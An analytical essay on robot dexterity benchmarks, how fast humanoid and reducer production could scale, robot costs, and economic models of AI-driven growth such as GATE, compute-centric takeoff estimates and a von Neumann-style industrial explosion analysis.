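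Robots now need less training for each new job. Until recently, the best results usually came from models tuned for a single task. Ai and colleagues found that one model, π0.7, could make espresso, fold laundry and build boxes about as well as their specialist models, and was faster at some laundry and box-building tasks. This worked partly because they labelled the training examples by speed, quality and mistakes, so the model could learn from failures without copying them. People can also talk the model through an unfamiliar job, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The researchers then used these spoken instructions to train a second model to give the same kind of directions in place of a person.

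Google DeepMind has made similar progress. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a model that can control an entire humanoid, and a smaller one that can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. Skills that transfer between bodies this easily would spread much faster than human skills, because nobody would have to train each robot separately.

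Humanoid robots' hands were their weak point in July. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a humanoid with five-fingered hands succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, 36% of attempts to screw one in, and 40% of attempts to close a ziplock bag. The same hand did both bulb tasks, so lack of strength can't explain the gap. Screwing a bulb in means finding the thread, which people do largely by feel, so the trouble could be poor touch or poor control. A simple two-fingered gripper reached 89.6% on precise insertion, according to eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*. The tasks differ, but this suggests that extra fingers are of little use until software can coordinate them.

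Four months later, DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5. It succeeded at closing a toolbox lid 93% of the time, up from 0% for an earlier model, at taking down a hanging mug 75% of the time, up from 29%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, up from 0%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). These were comparisons between control models, so most of the gain presumably came from software, which supports Cotra's view. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* advertises "human-level dexterity", but the model failed at the dustpan task about half the time, far more often than a person would.

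DeepMind also tried the new model on working car production lines. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of loose bins and put them into containers in the order they were needed on the line. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), though DeepMind did not publish the number of trials or the pace of the line. At one pick a minute, a 4% failure rate would require someone to step in more than twice an hour. Reaching 99.99% would mean 400 times fewer failures, and Waymo took a long time to make that kind of improvement.

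Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, thinks robots can get through that stretch faster than cars did. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he gave a median estimate of about five years for robots that can run a household unaided. A robot can usually try again after dropping a dish and learn from the mistake, which a car can't do after hitting someone. Robots can also start with narrow jobs alongside people who correct them, and AI now has enough common sense to guess the effects of a slippery floor. His argument seems right for folding and sorting, but less so for wiring a building or servicing a fab, where mistakes are expensive. New uses also still take some work. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains that when Physical Intelligence opened its models to other robot makers in October, it offered them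 a service for uploading their own data and adapting the model to each application.

Robot software is improving faster than Lee's comparison with delivery robots would suggest, but higher success rates on tasks do less to answer his point about durability. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory, even if it folds shirts well.

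### How fast factories could make them

The most detailed study of robot manufacturing comes from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, making demand almost unlimited. They estimate that manufacturers produced about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, in addition to the 16,000 humanoids. Output of arms doubles about every eight years, while output of humanoids doubles every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

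Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see how much a surge in demand could speed up production. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after the surge began.

| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
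| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 times |
| Small video-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |

They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases and apply it to a demand shock at the end of 2027. They assume the world would by then be making 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling that every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. Wartime acceleration would multiply that annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2, raising it to between 3.5 and 5.5. Three years of such growth gives roughly 9 to 34 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

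Next they checked whether factories and parts would limit production. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. Most Western countries need two years or more, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 very large factories, with around 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. None of this looks prohibitive for an industry with almost unlimited demand.

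Parts are a bigger problem, especially precision reducers. Motors spin fast but with little force, so most robot joints need these sets of gears to trade speed for force. The humanoid in the study uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, or more, which would make robots harder to produce in large numbers.

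Reducers are much easier to make than chips because they need accuracy to micrometres rather than nanometres, and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand rose suddenly. Allowing for this and for the time it takes to build factories, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

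These figures assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion and that robots don't build robots. Both assumptions make the estimated expansion slower than it would be in a world with very capable AI. As a starting point, ten million humanoids working day and night at human speed would put in as many hours as 42 million people on a 40-hour week, a small share of the billions who do physical work. If output then doubled every year, it would take nearly seven more years to reach a billion robots a year.

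### What a robot would cost

Demand on that scale requires cheap robots. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd starts with a humanoid that costs about $100,000, when companies make perhaps 10,000 a year. He assumes the cost will fall about 20% with each doubling of production, as the price of solar power did. Ten doublings would raise production about a thousandfold and cut the cost to about $10,700.

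The result depends heavily on the 20% rate. Todd mentions rates from 5% to 40% in other industries, and over ten doublings those two extremes would give costs of about $60,000 and $600. He thinks the cost could eventually fall to about $2,000, because a humanoid contains only a tenth as much material as a car. That estimate is already doubled in case fine motor parts stay difficult to make.

A $10,000 robot that worked non-stop for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance might double that, and electricity would add 3 cents. The AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but this cost would become negligible within six years if the AI kept getting three times more efficient each year. The total would then be under $1 an hour, far below wages in rich countries. This estimate depends heavily on durability, which Lee worries about. If the robot had to be replaced after a week, the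 hardware alone would cost about $60 an hour.

Todd is also more optimistic than Epoch about how many robots can be built. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms in total, and a robot weighs about 80 kilograms. He calculates that if car factories could switch to robots at 50% efficiency, they could be making roughly a billion a year, perhaps in under five years. Without the car factories, getting from 10,000 to a billion by doubling every year would take 17 years. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than any in the past.

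A reader who seemed to know manufacturing objected that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on layers of suppliers, and robots need precise parts and careful calibration that cars do not. The reader thought scaling up would take 20 years. That may be too pessimistic, but Epoch's count of parts supports the objection. A billion humanoids of the kind in its study would need 6 billion planetary reducers a year, about 2,000 times current production, so weight is a poor guide to how easily a factory can switch products.

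### Whether factories need humanoids

AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* argues that humanoids are the wrong machines for factories. Mass production breaks a task into simple motions and gives each one to a specialised device. Suppose a product takes 1,000 motions. A chain of 1,000 single-motion devices can do the work of 1,000 general-purpose robots. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain produces a thousand times as much per dollar. Designing the devices is the expensive part, so AI that designs machines would matter more than AI that controls robots.

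The thousandfold figure is only an illustration, and it applies to products made in huge numbers. But if the argument is right, counts of humanoids understate how fast manufacturing could grow. The argument applies less to building sites, repairs and old mines, where the work keeps changing and the surroundings can't be designed to suit the machine. AI Prospects argues that these jobs matter little for factory output because they come up rarely, and accepts that people may keep doing some of them.

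Lee also expects specialised machines to win, with people carrying parts to them and fixing them when they break. He takes this as a reason to think self-sufficient AI is far away, since a person can still be needed for the last 1% of a job long after machines have taken over the rest. Both views could be right. A factory that needs one worker instead of a hundred can expand very quickly while there are people to hire, but it will stop if that one worker leaves and isn't replaced.

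## Models of how fast an automated economy could grow

A factory that stops because its one worker has left is an extreme bottleneck. More often, extra amounts of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another. Models of AI and growth often describe this with a formula such as

Y = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, and L is thinking labour. K and L both start at 1. The number ρ (rho) sets how well they can replace each other, and when it is below zero, each is a bottleneck for the other. If AI makes L unlimited while K stays at 1, the L term shrinks to nothing and output can never exceed 0.5^(1/ρ).

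| ρ | Most that unlimited thinking can raise output |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | 16 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −1 | 2 times |
| −2 | 1.4 times |

Nobody has measured ρ for an economy with unlimited thinking, because none has ever existed. The estimates for today's economy that Epoch AI consulted for its own model range from about −1.2 to −0.15. In this formula, a ρ of −1.2 would limit the gain to 1.8 times, and a ρ of −0.15 would limit it to about 100 times. Both limits assume K stays the same. If AI and robots can build more machines, the limit rises in proportion to K, and growth then depends on how fast physical capital can multiply.

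### Models built around computing power

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He guessed that training the more capable AI would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute. In his best-guess scenario, closing that gap would take about 12 years with human investment alone, but about 5 if AI also helped with its own research. When he let the uncertain inputs vary, the median was about 3 years, with a tenth of the runs taking less than 0.8 years and a tenth taking more than 12.5.

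Those three years cover only cognitive tasks, which Davidson defined as tasks that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. For a plumber, that includes making sense of what they see but not turning the wrench. The model also ignores delays in putting AI to use. Partly for that reason, Davidson's personal forecast was wider than the model's, with a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

Epoch AI's *GATE*, released in March 2025, models the whole economy. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute. With more compute, AI can do more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

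In GATE, capital costs more the faster it is added. At the default settings, adding chips equal to 10% of the existing stock each year costs about a third more than the normal price, while adding 100% per year costs ten times the normal price. For factories and other ordinary capital, adding 100% per year costs only one and a half times the normal price.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that economic growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of tasks.

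A simple calculation makes this less surprising. Suppose AI did 30% of tasks in unlimited quantity and everyone who used to do them moved to the other 70%. With GATE's default ρ of −0.65, output from the same physical capital would rise by about 80%, or 22% a year if spread over three years. If nobody changed jobs, output would rise by only 43%. Either gain would be mostly one-off, so growth would stay high only if AI kept taking over more tasks.

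Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's default forecast, in which the world economy grows by 23% in 2027 and the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025. They tried to lower it by assuming that investors doubt full automation, that AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, and that displaced workers never change jobs. With 40% of tasks automated, growth still reached 12% a year, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

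Epoch AI warns that GATE probably predicts badly close to full automation and beyond. For example, training of new AI stops in the model once AI can do everything people do, as if more capable AI would be worthless. The full paper, *GATE* (2025), also acknowledges that the model doesn't separate manual from cognitive tasks. In effect, the model assumes that sufficiently capable AI can do physical work, such as laying bricks, without robots.

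Epoch published two reviews that criticise GATE. The economist Ben Golub objects that the model keeps ρ fixed, although the way people and AI work together will surely change, and that it leaves out new kinds of work. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the model's assumptions amount to ignoring superhuman AI, which might, for example, build chip factories much faster. Both objections seem right, and they push the forecast in different directions. GATE is therefore better evidence that partial automation could raise growth a great deal than for any particular growth rate.

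### The industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note, focuses on the machines that an automated economy would still need to build. An industrial explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. They expect it to start later than an intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first, because a factory takes longer to copy than a program.

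Davidson and Hadshar divide it into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps through phones with cameras. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, better management might triple what firms produce, and office workers moving to manual jobs might double the workforce. They put the combined gain at about tenfold. That seems too high for output, because it leaves out the extra machines these workers would need. If L in the opening formula stood for all labour and ρ were −1, ten times as much labour with the same machines would multiply output by only 1.8.

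In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and factories can reproduce themselves. The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Small things, such as bacteria, tend to copy themselves faster than large ones.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time for the number of robots in two ways. One starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The essay gives both figures in billions, which must be a mistake, since US businesses own about $27 trillion of equipment and structures.) At that rate, capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Labour accounts for roughly half the cost of making that capital, but automated factories could run day and night. They think AI management might also make factories two to four times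 as productive, which brings the estimate to about a year or less.

The other estimate starts from wages. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the average pace would do $240,000 of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would require building new factories in weeks, at great expense. Allowing for this raises the estimated doubling time to one to two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

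These estimates are fragile because they rely on today's prices. A robot's work is worth $240,000 only while human wages set its price, and a large supply of robots would push that price down. The appendix ends with a less precise range of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

Davidson and Hadshar also expect the process to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. They think the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If that took three doublings and the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take about 4.4 years instead of ten. They suggest that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies and rats reproduce that fast. These animals show that rapid copying is physically possible, but building robots requires materials such as steel, which animals don't have to make.

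### How fast factories could copy themselves

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on the whole supply chain instead of a single ratio. The data come from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes electricity and ore. The 2017 tables cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

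The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest growth possible in an economy that reinvests everything it makes. An invented economy with one product shows how. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents of equipment and requires 80 cents of equipment in place. That leaves 50 cents to invest, so the stock of equipment can grow at a rate of 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63 a year. With hundreds of products, the same sum has to balance for all of them at once:

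output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital required

The mix of industries that gives the highest growth rate contains far more machinery, metals and construction than today's economy, and far fewer consumer goods and services.

Binder adds robots and computing to the tables as two more industries. Each robot body costs $30,000 and works the hours of about four people. If factories kept their present hours, the economy could grow at a continuous rate of 0.56 a year, doubling in about 15 months (0.69 divided by the rate). Making labour free would raise the rate only to 0.61. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive would lengthen the doubling time to just over two years.

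Running factories longer matters more than making robots cheaper. If plants produced as much as their operators tell the Census Bureau they could in a national emergency, the rate would be 0.79. The table starts with that rate and adds other limits.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing, all output reinvested | 0.79 | Under 11 months |
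| Also costlier mining and energy, and construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Also people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Construction delays waste a lot of potential growth in an economy expanding this fast. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, materials that sat for two years in an unfinished factory could have grown almost fivefold elsewhere. The table uses average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. This is optimistic by present standards, since most factories take one to two years to build. But builders use the materials gradually, so the average delay is only about half the construction time.

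Mining matters less, because it makes up only about 1% of output. Miners would have to dig up more rock for each tonne of copper, but aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is harder to replace, and cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Binder finds that an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

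The consumption row depends on how much people save. Binder estimates that if they reinvested half of output, the economy and the goods and services people receive would both double every 20 months.

These calculations assume that production methods stay as they were in 2017, when labour was expensive. Cheap robots would make some older methods attractive again. A steel mill in 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but used less machinery per tonne. Reviving such methods, removing offices that only people need and building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. That range is less certain, partly because it assumes that permits take no time and that builders match the fastest construction on record.

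### Getting there from today's economy

The US economy could not start growing at these rates immediately, because it makes too few of the machines that make machines. A simplified version of the transition shows how long the change might take. Suppose investors put a share i of each year's output into a separate, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. If producing a dollar of yearly output takes k dollars of capital, the new sector matches the old economy, doubling total output, after

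t = (1/g) · ln(1 + gk/i)

years. In the United States, k is about 3, and about 13% of output goes into physical capital such as structures and equipment. With g at 0.6, investing all of that 13% gives a first doubling in 4.5 years. Investing only 0.1% of output gives 12.5 years, so cutting investment by a factor of 130 makes the wait less than three times as long. A lower growth rate matters more. With 13% invested, halving g to 0.3 raises the time from 4.5 years to 6.9.

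Binder's fuller model covers 71 sectors and keeps consumption at or above today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy makes little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity and other utilities grow more slowly because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital to expand. On the most plausible assumptions about saving and construction, power output takes four to five years to double. With half of output saved and a half-year construction delay, for example, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second only another 2.3, because by then the economy has the right mix of industries. With one-year delays and 30% saved, the first doubling still takes less than seven years.

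In this model, a shortage of robots does not slow the transition. The number of robots passes 20 million by about the fourth year, broadly in line with Epoch's estimates of what manufacturers could make.

### What could slow the build-out

Binder's four to five years start from full automation, so they leave out the time needed to develop robots that can do all the work. Timothy B. Lee estimates that going from a good prototype to a sufficient supply of robots will take 10 to 20 years, which covers much of that missing time. The two periods could overlap, though, if robots learn some jobs earlier than others. Companies would then start building automated factories before robots can do every job, and the economy would have shifted towards making machinery by the time full automation arrives.

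Some tasks might never be automated. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, argue that these "weak links" restrain explosive growth, because the tasks that machines can't do limit the value of the tasks they can. Binder replies that automation frees people to do the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the rest.

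Allowing no substitution between tasks lowers the 20-fold figure, while assuming that everybody can move to the remaining jobs raises it. If nobody could move and tasks could not substitute for one another, output would not grow at all. Binder's reply is convincing if the remaining jobs are easy to learn, such as carrying parts between machines, but less so if they are specialised, such as tuning the machines in a chip factory, because training enough people would take years.

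Another objection is that research yields less and less as new ideas get harder to find. This is a problem for forecasts that depend on ever-faster invention, but Binder's calculation assumes no new inventions after the robots. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticizes the growth theory behind earlier forecasts but still predicts a large acceleration in science and technology. Diminishing returns to physical resources apply more directly to Binder's economy, and he includes the main ones in the costs of mining and energy.

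Chips are a weaker point, because a delay at ASML would disappear into the average for one of the model's 71 broad sectors.

People would also have to want all this output. AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* points out that 30% annual growth would mean unprecedented increases in consumption. But demand seems unlikely to run out early. Binder calculates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. Governments competing for military power could use even more.

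Slow adoption limits takeoff speed more than Binder suggests. He calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over whether sufficiently capable AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for predicting the year of an industrial explosion. But the delay matters for takeoff speed, because three years of slow adoption would lengthen a first doubling of four to five years by more than half.

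Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but not stop it, because any state or country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. The investment formula partly supports this, since investing even 0.1% of output is enough to get started. But a permissive country would still need advanced chips, which depend on ASML's tools, so a few governments acting together could hold it back for a long time. A forum post sharing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, makes the fair point that his analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

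### When the clock might start

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change is the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. That progress is better evidence about AI research than about fields where experts learn from slow experiments.

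Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project at Epoch, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

The dates conflict less than they seem to, because they refer to different milestones. AI could match every expert by 2030 while robots still struggled to wire a building. Binder's four to five years for power output to first double would begin only once robots could do such work. If that happened in 2040 and companies had built little in advance, output would first double in about 2044 or 2045.
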